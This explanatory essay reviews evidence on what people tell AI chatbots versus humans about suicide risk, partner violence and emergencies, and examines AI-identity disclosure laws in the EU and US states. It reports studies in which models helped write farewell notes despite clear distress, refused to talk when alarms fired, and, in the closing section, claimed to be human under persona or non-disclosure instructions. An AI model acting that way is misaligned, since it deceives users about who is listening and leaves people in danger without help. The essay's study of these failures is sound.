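Surveys suggest that people care more about the listener in front of them than about later readers. Gratch and colleagues describe a method in which an interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. Respondents know someone will eventually open the envelope, but they answer more honestly than when the interviewer learns the answer at once.

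The SimSensei results may not apply to a service that stores what people say under their own names. The researchers told both groups that the system preserved their anonymity, and did not measure trust or concern about privacy. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) consider records as well as stigma among the barriers to reporting symptoms.

Experience may also change what people believe about computers. When Weisband and Kiesler wrote in 1996, people might have thought an answer was gone for good once it vanished from the screen. Someone who can scroll back through last month's conversations with a chatbot has less reason to think so. But computers have never felt private to everyone. Robling, Ingledew and colleagues (2010), in *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode*, cite evidence that they can make people feel less private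 as well as more.

People seem to guard their identity more closely than their symptoms, so a person could be candid with an anonymous chatbot but much more guarded with one run by their own clinic, even if both used the same model and asked the same questions. The advantage of the clinic's chatbot is that a doctor can act on the answers, which may be why the patient is using it.

### Does a human face bring the fear back?

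If people confide in a machine because nobody is there to judge them, they might confide less when it looks human. The evidence is mixed. Robling and colleagues cite an experiment by Sproull and colleagues in which people gave more socially desirable answers to a human-like interface than to plain text, but they also note that other survey researchers found little sign of this effect.

Conrad and colleagues describe a study by Lind and colleagues that compared a human interviewer with automated ones for questions about alcohol, drugs and sex. People revealed more to an automated voice without a face than to the human. When the automated interviewer had an animated face, there was little or no difference. On some questions, people revealed less to a face that moved a lot than to one that moved less.

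This is consistent with the SimSensei experiment, where people were less afraid of an interviewer with a face when it was labelled "automated". Everyone there saw the same face, so the experiment tested only the label. People might have been even more open with just a voice or a text box. Gratch and colleagues accept that a virtual human may lead to more impression management than a plain questionnaire. They also cite a study in which people's answers to a virtual human became more socially desirable over time, while answers to a text-based system became less so.

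Chatbots may have the same problem. *From robots to chatbots* summarises a study of counselling sessions in which people revealed less when the chatbot had a visual appearance, especially if it also had an introverted personality.

A human face doesn't always make people more guarded. *Video in Survey Interviews* compared live video interviewers, recorded interviewers and an ordinary web survey. To measure how much people revealed, judges rated how uncomfortable each answer would be to give. People revealed less to a live interviewer than in the web survey, but at least as much to a recorded interviewer as in the web survey. A recorded interviewer has a human face but can't react to an answer, so people may hold back because the interviewer could react, rather than because they see a face.

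## What does this mean when someone reports danger to an AI?

Someone in danger often has to admit something stigmatised and then describe it in detail. Asking women privately on a computer can uncover partner violence that they don't mention to a doctor, though the fairest trial found no difference. The evidence on suicidal thoughts is thinner, and most recent research tests how chatbots respond, not what people tell them. No study seems to have compared what people tell an AI chatbot about suicidal thoughts or a violent partner with what they tell a human. The idea that people leave out more when they talk to an AI is inferred from other settings, such as the Würzburg symptom reports.

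### The facts that decide the response

A safety-critical account is a report in which leaving out one fact, such as that the headache came on suddenly, could lead to serious harm. The table gives a simplified list of the facts a helper needs first in four situations.

| Situation | Facts that decide the response |
|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Whether the person is thinking of suicide, has a plan, has the means, and when they might act |
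| Violence by a partner | Whether the person is in danger now, what the partner has done, whether there is a weapon, and whether the partner can see the messages |
| Abuse of a child | What happened, whether the child is safe now, and whether the suspected abuser can still reach the child |
| Emergency call | Where it is, what happened, whether anyone is unconscious or not breathing, and whether the danger continues |

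A person with suicidal thoughts but no plan may need a long conversation and an appointment this week. Someone who has a plan and the means, and intends to act tonight, needs a human immediately. Anthropic's procedures for reports that a Claude user may be at risk of suicide take into account how specific and imminent the risk is.

Hospital staff ask patients about these facts directly, while a chatbot's users mostly decide for themselves what to mention. *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* lists standard questions that staff usually ask aloud, such as "In the past few weeks, have you wished you were dead?"

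When someone reports partner violence, the helper also has to know whether it is safe to reply. A helpline number that appears on a shared phone could put the person in more danger than no reply would.

### How small gaps add up

Suppose people volunteer each of the four facts about suicide risk with probability 0.8, and mentioning one fact doesn't affect whether they mention another. All four facts then appear in 41% of accounts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If people are slightly less forthcoming with an AI, so that the probability falls to 0.7, all four appear in only 24%.

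The average account would hardly change, going from 3.2 facts to 2.8, but the number of complete accounts would fall by about two fifths.

These probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that people mention each of the four facts independently. In reality, someone who describes a plan will often mention the means as well. At the extreme, if people mentioned either all four facts or none, 80% of accounts would be complete at the higher probability and 70% at the lower one, a much smaller gap.

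Follow-up questions would also shrink the gap. If the AI asked for every missing fact and got it nine times out of ten, 92% of accounts would be complete at the higher probability and 89% at the lower one.

### Suicide risk: computer or clinician?

The most direct evidence on suicide is a 1989 study by Levine and colleagues, summarised in *Information and communication technology-based interventions for suicide prevention implemented in clinical settings*. A computer interview appeared to predict suicidality better than a clinician's interview did, and patients seemed willing to tell the computer things they might not tell the clinician.

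Greater candour may not fully explain why the computer predicted better than the clinicians. Patients' personalities also influenced how the clinicians saw their symptoms, so the computer might have done better even if patients had told both the same things.

*Utility, validity, feasibility and acceptability of a clinician-administered depression, two-question screening tool*, a recent study, reports a similar pattern for depression. Patients at a multiple sclerosis clinic answered the same two questions on a screen and to a clinician. On the screen, 51.3% said yes to at least one question, compared with 38.9% to the clinician. However, low mood is easier to admit than a suicide plan. A clinician can also act on a plan immediately, which may lead someone to mention it or to hide it.

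Like the surveys, both studies asked direct questions, so they don't show that people will raise suicide themselves or describe it fully.

### Partner violence: computer or clinician?

Researchers have studied partner violence more thoroughly. *Approaches to screening for intimate partner violence in health care settings* (2006) reports the fairest comparison, a trial of about 2,460 women at emergency departments, family practices and women's health clinics in Ontario. The researchers randomly assigned each clinic day or shift to one of three methods: questions from a doctor or nurse, a paper questionnaire, or a computer questionnaire.

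Between 4.1% and 17.7% of the women reported violence in the past year, depending on how they were asked, the set of questions and the type of clinic. Asking by computer did not increase the number of reports. The women liked face-to-face questions least, so people may prefer answering a computer without disclosing more to it.

*Electronic Health Record–Based Screening for Intimate Partner Violence* (Lenert, Rheingold and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger difference. At 15 clinics in South Carolina, staff asked other adults to leave the examination room and let the patient answer three questions on the computer there. This identified 130 of 8,895 women (1.5%), whereas the clinics' usual method, a checklist that nurses completed, had identified 9 of 17,433 (about 0.05%).

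However, the nurses filled in the checklist from their own judgement instead of asking standard questions, so most of the difference may come from asking women about violence at all, which a nurse could also do.

*Computer-assisted screening for intimate partner violence and control* (Ahmad, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2009) also compared screening by computer with usual care. At a family practice in Toronto, 144 women answered questions on a computer before seeing their doctor, who received a report of the answers. Another 149 women had an ordinary appointment. Recordings of the appointments showed that doctors detected women at risk about twice as often with the report, but the plausible range was from slightly less often to four times as often. The evidence that the report led to more conversations about violence was stronger (1.4 times as many, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 1.9).

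Some women report violence to a computer but not to a health professional, and others do the reverse. *Effectiveness of ICT-based intimate partner violence interventions* describes a study that screened 250 women both ways. Of these, 85 reported violence to the computer and 67 reported it in person. Sixty did both, which leaves about 25 who told only the computer and seven who told only the professional. Screening by computer alone would have found more women than screening in person alone, but it would have missed those seven.

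People don't always disclose more to a computer than to a person. The same review includes a study of African American women at a nutrition programme for mothers and young children, who were less likely to report violence to a computer than in person. *Tools for the identification of victims of domestic abuse and modern slavery* found that remote screening usually produced more reports than face-to-face conversations, with two exceptions. One was in Portugal, where the researchers suggested that women might prefer a personal approach when discussing painful experiences.

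The largest numbers come from the Crime Survey for England and Wales. *Mainstreaming domestic and gender-based violence into sociology and the criminology of violence* reports that in 2011/12, interviewers' questions gave an estimate of 185,000 victims of domestic violence, while questions that people answered by typing gave an estimate of 702,000, 3.8 times as many. The typed questions were slightly different, which may account for part of the difference. People also knew they were answering a survey, and might have been more careful with a service that could send someone to their home.

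The wording of the question also matters. In the South Carolina trial, women reported in 90 of 9,707 completed questionnaires that someone at home had hurt them in the past year, but in only 12 that they felt unsafe in their current relationship. Some of these women may have meant a former partner or a relative, but a chatbot that asked only "Do you feel safe?" could still miss much of the violence.

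Staff in that trial had also cleared other people from the room with the computer. Someone writing to a chatbot at home may be sitting next to a violent partner or share a password with them. Results from clinics may therefore overstate how much people will tell an AI at home, even if they fear its judgement less than a doctor's.

### How do people raise suicidal thoughts with a chatbot?

People do raise suicide with general chatbots, but developers' figures don't show how often they hint at it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users (1,500 per million) have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages (one in 2,000) contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

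These two figures can't be used to calculate the share of people who only hint, because one counts people who show explicit signs and the other counts messages with explicit or implicit signs. OpenAI also warns that such conversations are hard to detect, and those in which people hint are probably the hardest. The number of people who raise suicide indirectly could be well above what any developer reports.

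Some people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before she died, confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. A single case can't show how common this is, or whether she would have confided in a person if she hadn't had a chatbot.

A survey could help answer the first question and, unlike chat logs, could count the people who stay silent. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* uses Dutch data in which people reported whether they had seriously thought about ending their lives and, if so, whether they had discussed it with anyone. Adding chatbots to the list of possible confidants would show how many people tell only a machine and how many tell neither a machine nor a person.

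### How do chatbots respond to hints?

Chatbots respond well to most single messages that express clear risk, but less reliably when the risk emerges gradually or the user only hints at it. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* reports that its Claude 4.5 models, released in late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% to 99.3% of single requests involving clear risk. In longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%.

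The tests with longer conversations used a higher standard. For example, they measured whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered help without being overbearing. The lower scores on these tests therefore don't prove that the models missed hints.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with hints more directly. An ordinary request can mean something different if the user expressed distress an hour earlier or in a different conversation. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect such signs, and had another model write short, temporary notes about them for use in serious cases. In tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses increased by 50% in long conversations, and by 39% across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant. These are relative gains, so 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

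Independent tests have found the same weakness. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (May 2026) reported on 300 role plays about suicide that clinicians designed for the company Mpathic. The six models tested generally handled explicit risk better than less clear cases.

Three months later, Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) described a much larger test by the nonprofit Transluce, which simulated over 50,000 conversations. Recent models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been clear. Some suggested seeking support but still wrote the material.

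A request to polish a farewell note contains no statement about suicide. If people treat AI as a tool and make requests without explaining them, the only warning they give may therefore be the task itself. This is a guess about real users, since both tests used simulated ones. OpenAI and Anthropic did give Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats to make its simulated users more lifelike.

An AI that recognises danger may still fail to give enough practical help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, using users' messages written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good reply. Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step towards practical help 35.3% of the time.

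In most of these failures, the models gave incomplete advice rather than none. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the failures and found that the models still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of the conversations, but in 8% they offered none that was adequate to the risk. The models also did no better as the danger became more urgent. They met about 70% of the weighted criteria when the user was planning self-harm and 72% when the user was acting on it.

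One model's filter was poorly targeted. It blocked replies in 34.2% of conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling eight models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more with users but did not reliably make their replies safer. Giving the models a response protocol developed by clinicians made their replies safer and reduced refusals. A fuller account from the user would therefore help only if the AI could also respond to it safely.

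### Two ways to misread a short account

When someone gives few details, an AI can take the missing details as a sign that there is no risk, or it can treat every short message as an emergency.

Silence is weak evidence of safety, because even a direct "no" is often weak evidence. Each of the two sets of questions in the Ontario trial identified fewer than half of the women whom a more detailed questionnaire classed as abused. Suppose that 100 women in a group of 1,000 have violent partners. With the more sensitive set of questions, about 51 of the 100 would screen negative, along with 843 of the other 900. A negative result would lower the probability that a woman has a violent partner only from 10% to about 6%. If nobody has asked her, her silence should lower it even less.

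Similarly, clinicians who treat current and former members of the military and their families found in *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* that standard questions helped bring out suicidal thoughts that clients didn't volunteer. They also saw a "no" as a chance to ask more if something about the client still worried them. An AI that responds to "I can't sleep, everything is pointless" with only sleep advice is assuming the person isn't suicidal without asking, when asking might help prevent a death.

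Treating every short message as an emergency avoids that mistake but causes many false alarms, because danger is rare. If OpenAI's 0.15% is the share of users at risk in a given week, then 150 of every 100,000 users are at risk. An AI that recognised 95% of them but also flagged 2% of everyone else would identify about 143 people at risk and wrongly flag 1,997 others, so about 14 in every 15 alarms would be false. The 95% and 2% are invented, but OpenAI says its own detection also has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases.

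The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. A helpline number at the end of a reply briefly irritates the user. A visit from the police can be frightening or humiliating, takes officers away from other calls, and may make the person unwilling ever to mention such thoughts again. A conspicuous response to partner violence can alert the partner. Some systems respond to an alarm by refusing to talk, which leaves a person who really is in danger without help.

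As with the headache, an AI can avoid both errors by asking about the missing fact. It can also match its response to what it already knows by giving a helpline number early and saving an emergency call for clear signs of immediate danger.

### What patients find hard to put into words

Asking questions doesn't guarantee a good account, as an interview study of AI triage in Swedish primary care shows. For *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 healthcare professionals and 12 patients who had used the same system. Patients described their symptoms in an automated chat, answered a series of questions, and then waited while the system sent a report to staff. The interviews took place in early 2023, and the system did not use a language model.

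Staff and patients agreed that some problems were easier to describe than others. One professional said it was easier to explain "the stomach hurting compared to the mind hurting". A patient with simple symptoms found the questions easy, but thought stomach pain with loss of appetite would have been harder.

The format also removed context. One patient complained that single-line answers could hide a word such as "pregnant", which changes what nausea might mean. Another was in so much pain that a request to rate it felt like an insult. People in danger may have both problems, since fear makes it hard to think and a violent relationship takes more than one line to describe.

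Some patients exaggerated because they worried that a long list of questions would end without a consultation. One feared that an honest answer would lead only to a website with sleep advice. If an AI often underestimates danger, people may therefore learn to overstate it, giving staff less reason to believe their reports. Patients were also less comfortable giving information because they worried about who would see their answers and whether these might affect them later.

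One of the psychologists preferred to choose the right moment to ask about suicide, and felt that an AI isn't interested in the answer. That is a reasonable concern about trust, but there is evidence that some people answer questions more openly on a screen than with a clinician.

Even a complete account is useless if nobody reads it. One professional worried about a patient writing in the chat that they intended to kill themselves that night, when staff were not expected to read the message until the appointment. A patient pointed out that people who assume the doctor has read their answers won't repeat them. If the doctor hasn't read them, the doctor never learns what they said, and neither person notices.

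The patients in this study had problems such as coughs, rashes, insect bites and anxiety, so applying their experiences to suicide or violence is an inference. But the difficulty of describing emotional pain is clearly relevant.

### Children and emergency lines

Studies of adults may not apply to children. A child may not have words for what happened, may not know that it was wrong, or may fear what will happen to the family. The person writing could also be a worried teacher or a parent who suspects a relative. An AI needs to establish who is writing, because a child who is alone with the abuser can't safely follow the same advice as an adult in another house.

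In the Minnesota school study, pupils at computers close to others reported the least, which is a reason not to assume that children confide more in computers. At home, the person who might see the screen could be the abuser.

Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* (2025) looked at reports of suicidal thoughts, domestic violence and abuse, and found that none of the models it tested met basic clinical safety standards. Newer models may do better.

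When an AI is the first to answer an emergency line, short messages are less of a problem than in a chat about symptoms. "Fire, 12 Mill Road, two children upstairs" is in keyword style and is close to an ideal report. A longer, polite call that leaves out the address is worse, because nobody knows where to send help. The AI should therefore ask for the location first, in case the call drops.

Callers to a crisis line, by contrast, may phone because they want to talk to a person, and the relevant facts may come out only after several minutes. The survey evidence suggests that some would answer a direct question about suicide or drugs more openly if a machine asked it. The Würzburg experiment suggests that they might also volunteer slightly less useful detail. Neither the surveys nor the experiment included people in crisis, so either effect could be larger, smaller or absent on a real call.

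The handover from the AI to a human needs particular care on both kinds of line. A caller who has told the AI about a weapon may assume the dispatcher knows, just as the Swedish patient assumed the doctor had read the chat. The AI should pass on the facts it has and list the questions the caller didn't answer, so the dispatcher doesn't mistake "unknown" for "no weapon".

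## Does telling people they are talking to an AI make their information worse?

Telling people they are talking to an AI probably makes little difference to what they report if they already know it. People could give less detail after being told in settings where many would otherwise assume a human was listening, such as some phone lines. In two large experiments from 2026, a plain notice changed neither people's opinions nor their ratings of a chatbot, but the results don't cover how much detail people gave. In the European Union and several American states, companies often have to give the notice anyway and can choose only its wording and placement.

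### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied to AI systems that interact directly with people. The provider, meaning the company or public body that develops a system and offers it under its own name, must design it so that people clearly learn, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI.

Providers don't have to give notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that the system is an AI. They are also exempt if the law authorises the system for detecting or investigating crimes, but a system that the public can use to report a crime still needs a notice.

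The EU amended the AI Act less than a week before Article 50 began to apply. The amendment, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* summarises, took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not change the rules on identity notices. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 50* has only one amended paragraph, which concerns codes of practice for labelling AI-generated content. Providers of older systems also got extra time, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to such content. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

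The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) aren't binding, but they explain how the Commission interprets Article 50. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. Reminders will probably be necessary where users may be in distress, want health advice or become attached to an AI companion. Providers must also make sure users get a truthful answer when they ask whether they are talking to an AI.

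The Commission interprets the "obvious" exception narrowly. There must be almost no doubt that the user is talking to an AI, and a provider can't rely on the exception for a chatbot open to the general public, because children and people with disabilities may use it. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". Police chatbots, fraud hotlines and virtual assistants that take witness statements all need a notice. As a result, many people in the EU will now be told they are talking to an AI before they give safety-critical information.

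American rules vary by state. California's BOT Act has been in force since 2019, but as originally passed it applied to bots that mislead people online to sell something or influence a vote, so it had little bearing on someone describing symptoms or abuse. A newer California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing relationship. It requires the operator to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026).

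California also has a law, AB 3030, that since 2025 has required clinics to tell patients when a message about their care was written by AI and to explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Tennessee has barred AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals since July 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* lists California, Utah, Colorado and Maine as states with broader rules on telling users that they are dealing with an AI.

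Eichen and Leong (2026) report in *Chatbot laws* that 11 states had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. The table, based on MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, shows how often these laws require companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to an AI.

| States | Reminders for adults | Reminders for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
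| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | None required | Every three hours |

These rules have applied in New York since November 2025 and in California since January 2026, but they don't start in Oregon and Washington until 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

### The argument that notices harm information

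The argument has four steps:

1. People give less useful detail when they believe a machine will read it.
2. An identity notice makes people believe that a machine will read it.
3. So the notice makes their accounts less detailed.
4. Less detailed accounts lead to worse decisions.

The first step has some support from the Würzburg experiment, in which symptom reports written for a chatbot were 10.5% shorter than those written for a doctor and less suitable for judging urgency. The last step is true when the missing fact matters and nobody asks for it.

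The second step is the weak one, because a notice can only change what people believe they are talking to if they would otherwise have thought it was a human. Someone who opens a chatbot's app to ask about a headache already knows it's a chatbot. If they write less than they would to a doctor, the cause is that knowledge, which they would still have without the notice.

The Würzburg experiment compared a chatbot with a doctor, so it estimates what a service might lose by replacing a doctor with a chatbot. It doesn't estimate what the service would lose by adding a notice to a chatbot it already has. For that, the loss has to be multiplied by the share of people whose belief the notice could change:

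**Average loss = share of people misled without a notice × loss of detail among them**

With a text chatbot, the share of people who don't already realize they are talking to an AI can be tiny. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot. At least 98% of those who saw no label said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so a label could have corrected the belief of at most 2%. If those people then wrote 10.5% less, the average loss would be 2% × 10.5% = 0.21%, or about half a character in a 250-character symptom report.

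Participants answered after the conversation, when they had seen several of the chatbot's replies. More of them may have been unsure when they typed their first message, where someone reporting symptoms would put much of the detail.

If a phone line's voice were so natural that 60% of callers assumed it was human, and a notice reduced the detail those callers gave by the same 10.5%, the average loss across all callers would be 60% × 10.5% = 6.3%. The other 40% would already know they were talking to a machine, so their accounts wouldn't change. If callers use 200 words when they think they are talking to a person, each misled caller would use 21 fewer after the notice, and the average would fall by 12.6 words.

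The same calculation applies to a single fact. If learning about the AI stopped 10 in every 100 misled callers from mentioning a weapon, 6 in every 100 of all callers would leave it out because of the notice. On a line for people in danger, that would be a serious problem. But the 60% share of misled callers is invented, and the 10.5% measures the length of typed reports, so neither figure predicts what callers to a real line would do.

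The formula assumes that everyone who was misled hears the notice and believes it, and that the notice has no effect on people who already knew. But a notice could make those people think more about the machine and write differently, or its wording could put them off. Experiments that add a notice to an otherwise identical conversation can test this.

### What happened when researchers added a notice?

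In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot said at the start that it wasn't human, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. A drop of that size would reduce 20 buyers in every 100 customers to about 4.

The calls also became much shorter, and customers were curt. A customer who has decided not to buy has no reason to stay on the line, so this is weak evidence for the critics' fear that notices make people give less detail. Someone who calls about chest pain has good reason to keep talking because they need help.

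Luo and colleagues found that customers saw the chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic once they knew it was a machine, even though it had sold as well as proficient workers when customers didn't know. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly. Many more people have such experience now than in 2019, so telling customers might do less harm today.

Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt (2021), in *Trust me, I'm a bot*, looked at whether the stakes matter. They asked 201 people to imagine moving house and needing to transfer their electricity contract. Participants read a chat in which "Leon" solved the problem, and half of them then learned that Leon was a chatbot. In the high-stakes version, participants knew a failed transfer would mean a much higher monthly rate.

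When the stakes were high, the notice lowered trust in Leon from 6.56 to 6.10 on a 7-point scale. When they were low, trust fell only from 6.33 to 6.26, which could be chance. The difference between these two drops could also be chance (p = 0.085), so this is weak evidence that notices lower trust more when more is at stake. The scenario also involved an electricity bill, which is much less serious than a medical emergency.

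Participants didn't write anything themselves, and they learned about the chatbot only when the chat was over. Even those who saw no notice leaned towards thinking Leon was a chatbot. They averaged 3.02 on a scale from 1 (chatbot) to 7 (human), compared with 1.83 for those who saw the notice.

In a second experiment, with 197 people, Leon sometimes failed to transfer the contract. When it failed, the notice raised trust from 3.55 to 4.06. Mozafari and colleagues suggest that the notice gave people an explanation for the failure. People may therefore forgive a chatbot's mistakes more easily if they know it is a chatbot.

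Both studies are mainly of historical interest, because people now have far more experience with AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a chatbot based on GPT-5.6 argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. Another saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including those to persuade participants and hide this aim.

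Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no label and by 13.1 points with the AI label. Also telling people the chatbot's aim cut the rise to 6.3 points. Of the people shown the label, 97.8% remembered it. But 29.5% of those shown no label also thought they had seen one, which suggests that the label added little to what people already knew.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to confiding in someone. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the chatbot, whether they thought they were in the right, or whether they wanted to repair the relationship.

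A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong. The warning lowered trust slightly but did not reliably change what people thought about their own conflict.

| Experiment | What participants did | Effect of an identity notice | Evidence about what users said or wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Answered a sales call | Far fewer purchases | Shorter calls and curt customers |
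| Mozafari and colleagues | Read a finished chat | Lower trust when the stakes were high, higher trust after a failure | None, because they wrote nothing |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Debated a policy | No meaningful change in opinions or ratings | Number of messages |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Discussed a real conflict | No detectable change in ratings | None in the main results |

Only Luo and colleagues report a change in how users talked after an identity notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared the number of messages, but they give the comparison for people who had also read about the chatbot's aim. These people wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no label (3.4 against 3.0) and argued back more.

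The two 2026 experiments make it less likely that a notice has a large effect on people who already know they are dealing with an AI. They don't rule out an effect on how much detail people give, because people could rate a chatbot the same and still type less. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants wrote about real conflicts under randomly assigned banners, so their messages would be a good place to look for this.

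### Do repeated reminders make people hold back?

None of these experiments interrupted a conversation with a reminder and measured what people revealed afterwards. The closest evidence comes from the permanent banners in the two 2026 experiments, but people can ignore a banner more easily than a message that appears mid-chat.

A reminder every three hours will seldom affect how people report symptoms, because someone can describe a headache in a few minutes. The state laws mainly affect people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours. Some of them may be lonely or distressed, and the chatbot may be the only one they tell about suicidal thoughts.

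Suppose a woman has been talking to an AI companion for almost three hours and has just begun to describe her partner's violence. A reminder that she is talking to an AI could feel like a rebuff, and she might stop, or it could reassure her that no person is judging her. She already knows it is an AI, so the formula predicts no loss. Any effect would have to come from the interruption or from how the reminder makes her feel.

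The provider can reduce this risk without skipping the reminder. A reminder due every three hours could probably appear a little early, at a natural pause, so that it doesn't interrupt someone who is describing what happened. The wording matters too. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California and Oregon require the three-hour reminder for minors to suggest taking a break. This is sensible advice for a teenager who has been chatting all evening, but it could sound like a dismissal to one who has just mentioned abuse.

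The question comes up more often under the Commission's advice, because the Commission expects reminders in conversations about health and distress but doesn't say how often to give them. A provider that reminds users in every reply risks what the Commission calls "banner blindness", where people stop noticing a notice they have seen too often. Reminders that users don't notice won't make them give less detail, but also won't tell them they are talking to an AI.

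### Should a service hide the AI to get more detail?

Even if a notice led people to give less detail, there would be strong reasons to give it, one of which is consent. People decide what to reveal partly based on who is listening, and they can't decide properly if a service misleads them about that. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, warn that people who don't realise they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information they would otherwise have kept private, or trust its advice too much.

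If a service gets more detail by hiding its AI, the extra detail is what people would have withheld had they known they were talking to one. They sometimes have a good reason to withhold it. A woman may be willing to tell a nurse about her partner's violence but not want a company to store a transcript of it, and hiding the AI takes that choice away from her.

The best reply to the claim that people withhold facts from an AI to protect their privacy is that many leave them out by mistake. A man who doesn't tell a chatbot that his headache started while he was lifting weights may think it can't use the information. If the headache is a sign of bleeding in his brain, leaving that out could kill him, so he might well prefer to have been misled into thinking he was talking to a person.

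But a service can correct that mistake honestly, by telling him that the detail matters or by asking for it. Hiding the AI would be worth considering only if honest methods had failed and the loss was large, and there is no good evidence of either.

People may also discover that a service hid its AI from them. As an invented example, suppose 600 callers would assume they were talking to a human, and hiding the AI gets 10.5% more detail from each of them. The service gains as much detail as 63 full accounts contain. If more than 63 of those callers discovered the deception and didn't report their next problem, the service would lose more detail than it had gained. This comparison understates the harm, because a missing report of chest pain is worse than many slightly shorter reports.

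It is uncertain how badly people react when they discover they were talking to a machine. In Mozafari and colleagues' high-stakes version, participants who learned at the end that Leon was a chatbot rated his integrity only slightly lower (6.13 against 6.42), and the difference could be chance. But the company itself told them, and the conversation was about an electricity contract. Someone who finds out by accident that the "nurse" they told about their overdose was a machine could feel much more betrayed.

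The damage could also spread to other services. Gausen and colleagues worry that people who can't tell whether they are dealing with an AI will become suspicious by default. A caller to a crisis line might then spend the first minutes testing whether the volunteer is real.

A notice may also make people more candid, since some seem to fear a machine's judgement less than a person's. The "loss" in the formula could therefore be a gain when the facts are embarrassing. If 60% of callers were misled, and 5% of those would admit to taking drugs only after learning that no person was listening, the notice would lead 3 more in every 100 callers to admit it.

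Finally, people need to know who can act on what they say. Someone who believes they are telling a human about an overdose may hang up and wait for an ambulance, even if they were talking to an AI that can't call one. A notice that they are talking to an AI would give them a reason to ask whether it can send help, or to call the emergency number themselves.

Telling users that they are talking to an AI only partly solves this problem. Some AI systems pass urgent reports to staff and others don't, but the notice "You are interacting with an AI system" is accurate for both. Article 50 doesn't require providers to say whether humans are involved, so a provider could comply and still leave users unsure whether anyone will read their messages.

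### Do models say they are AI when people ask?

Users who are unsure whether they are talking to an AI can ask, but they can't rely on the answer. Gausen and colleagues asked six language models 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?". They tested each version with 35 sets of instructions and repeated every combination ten times, for 7,000 tests per model. An answer counted as a success only if it clearly stated that the model was an AI, so evasive answers, such as one that called the question "kinda deep", were failures.

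When given ordinary instructions to be a helpful assistant, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. When the instructions gave the model a simple role, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most of them. When the instructions told the models not to disclose that they were AI, all six disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" raised the rate only a little, and it stayed below 25% under such instructions.

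The problem can therefore occur without fraud. A clinic that gives its chatbot a name, an age and a friendly personality might unintentionally cause it to claim to be human. Patients who ask and get a false answer would then count in the formula's misled group, and would have more reason than most to feel deceived if they found out.

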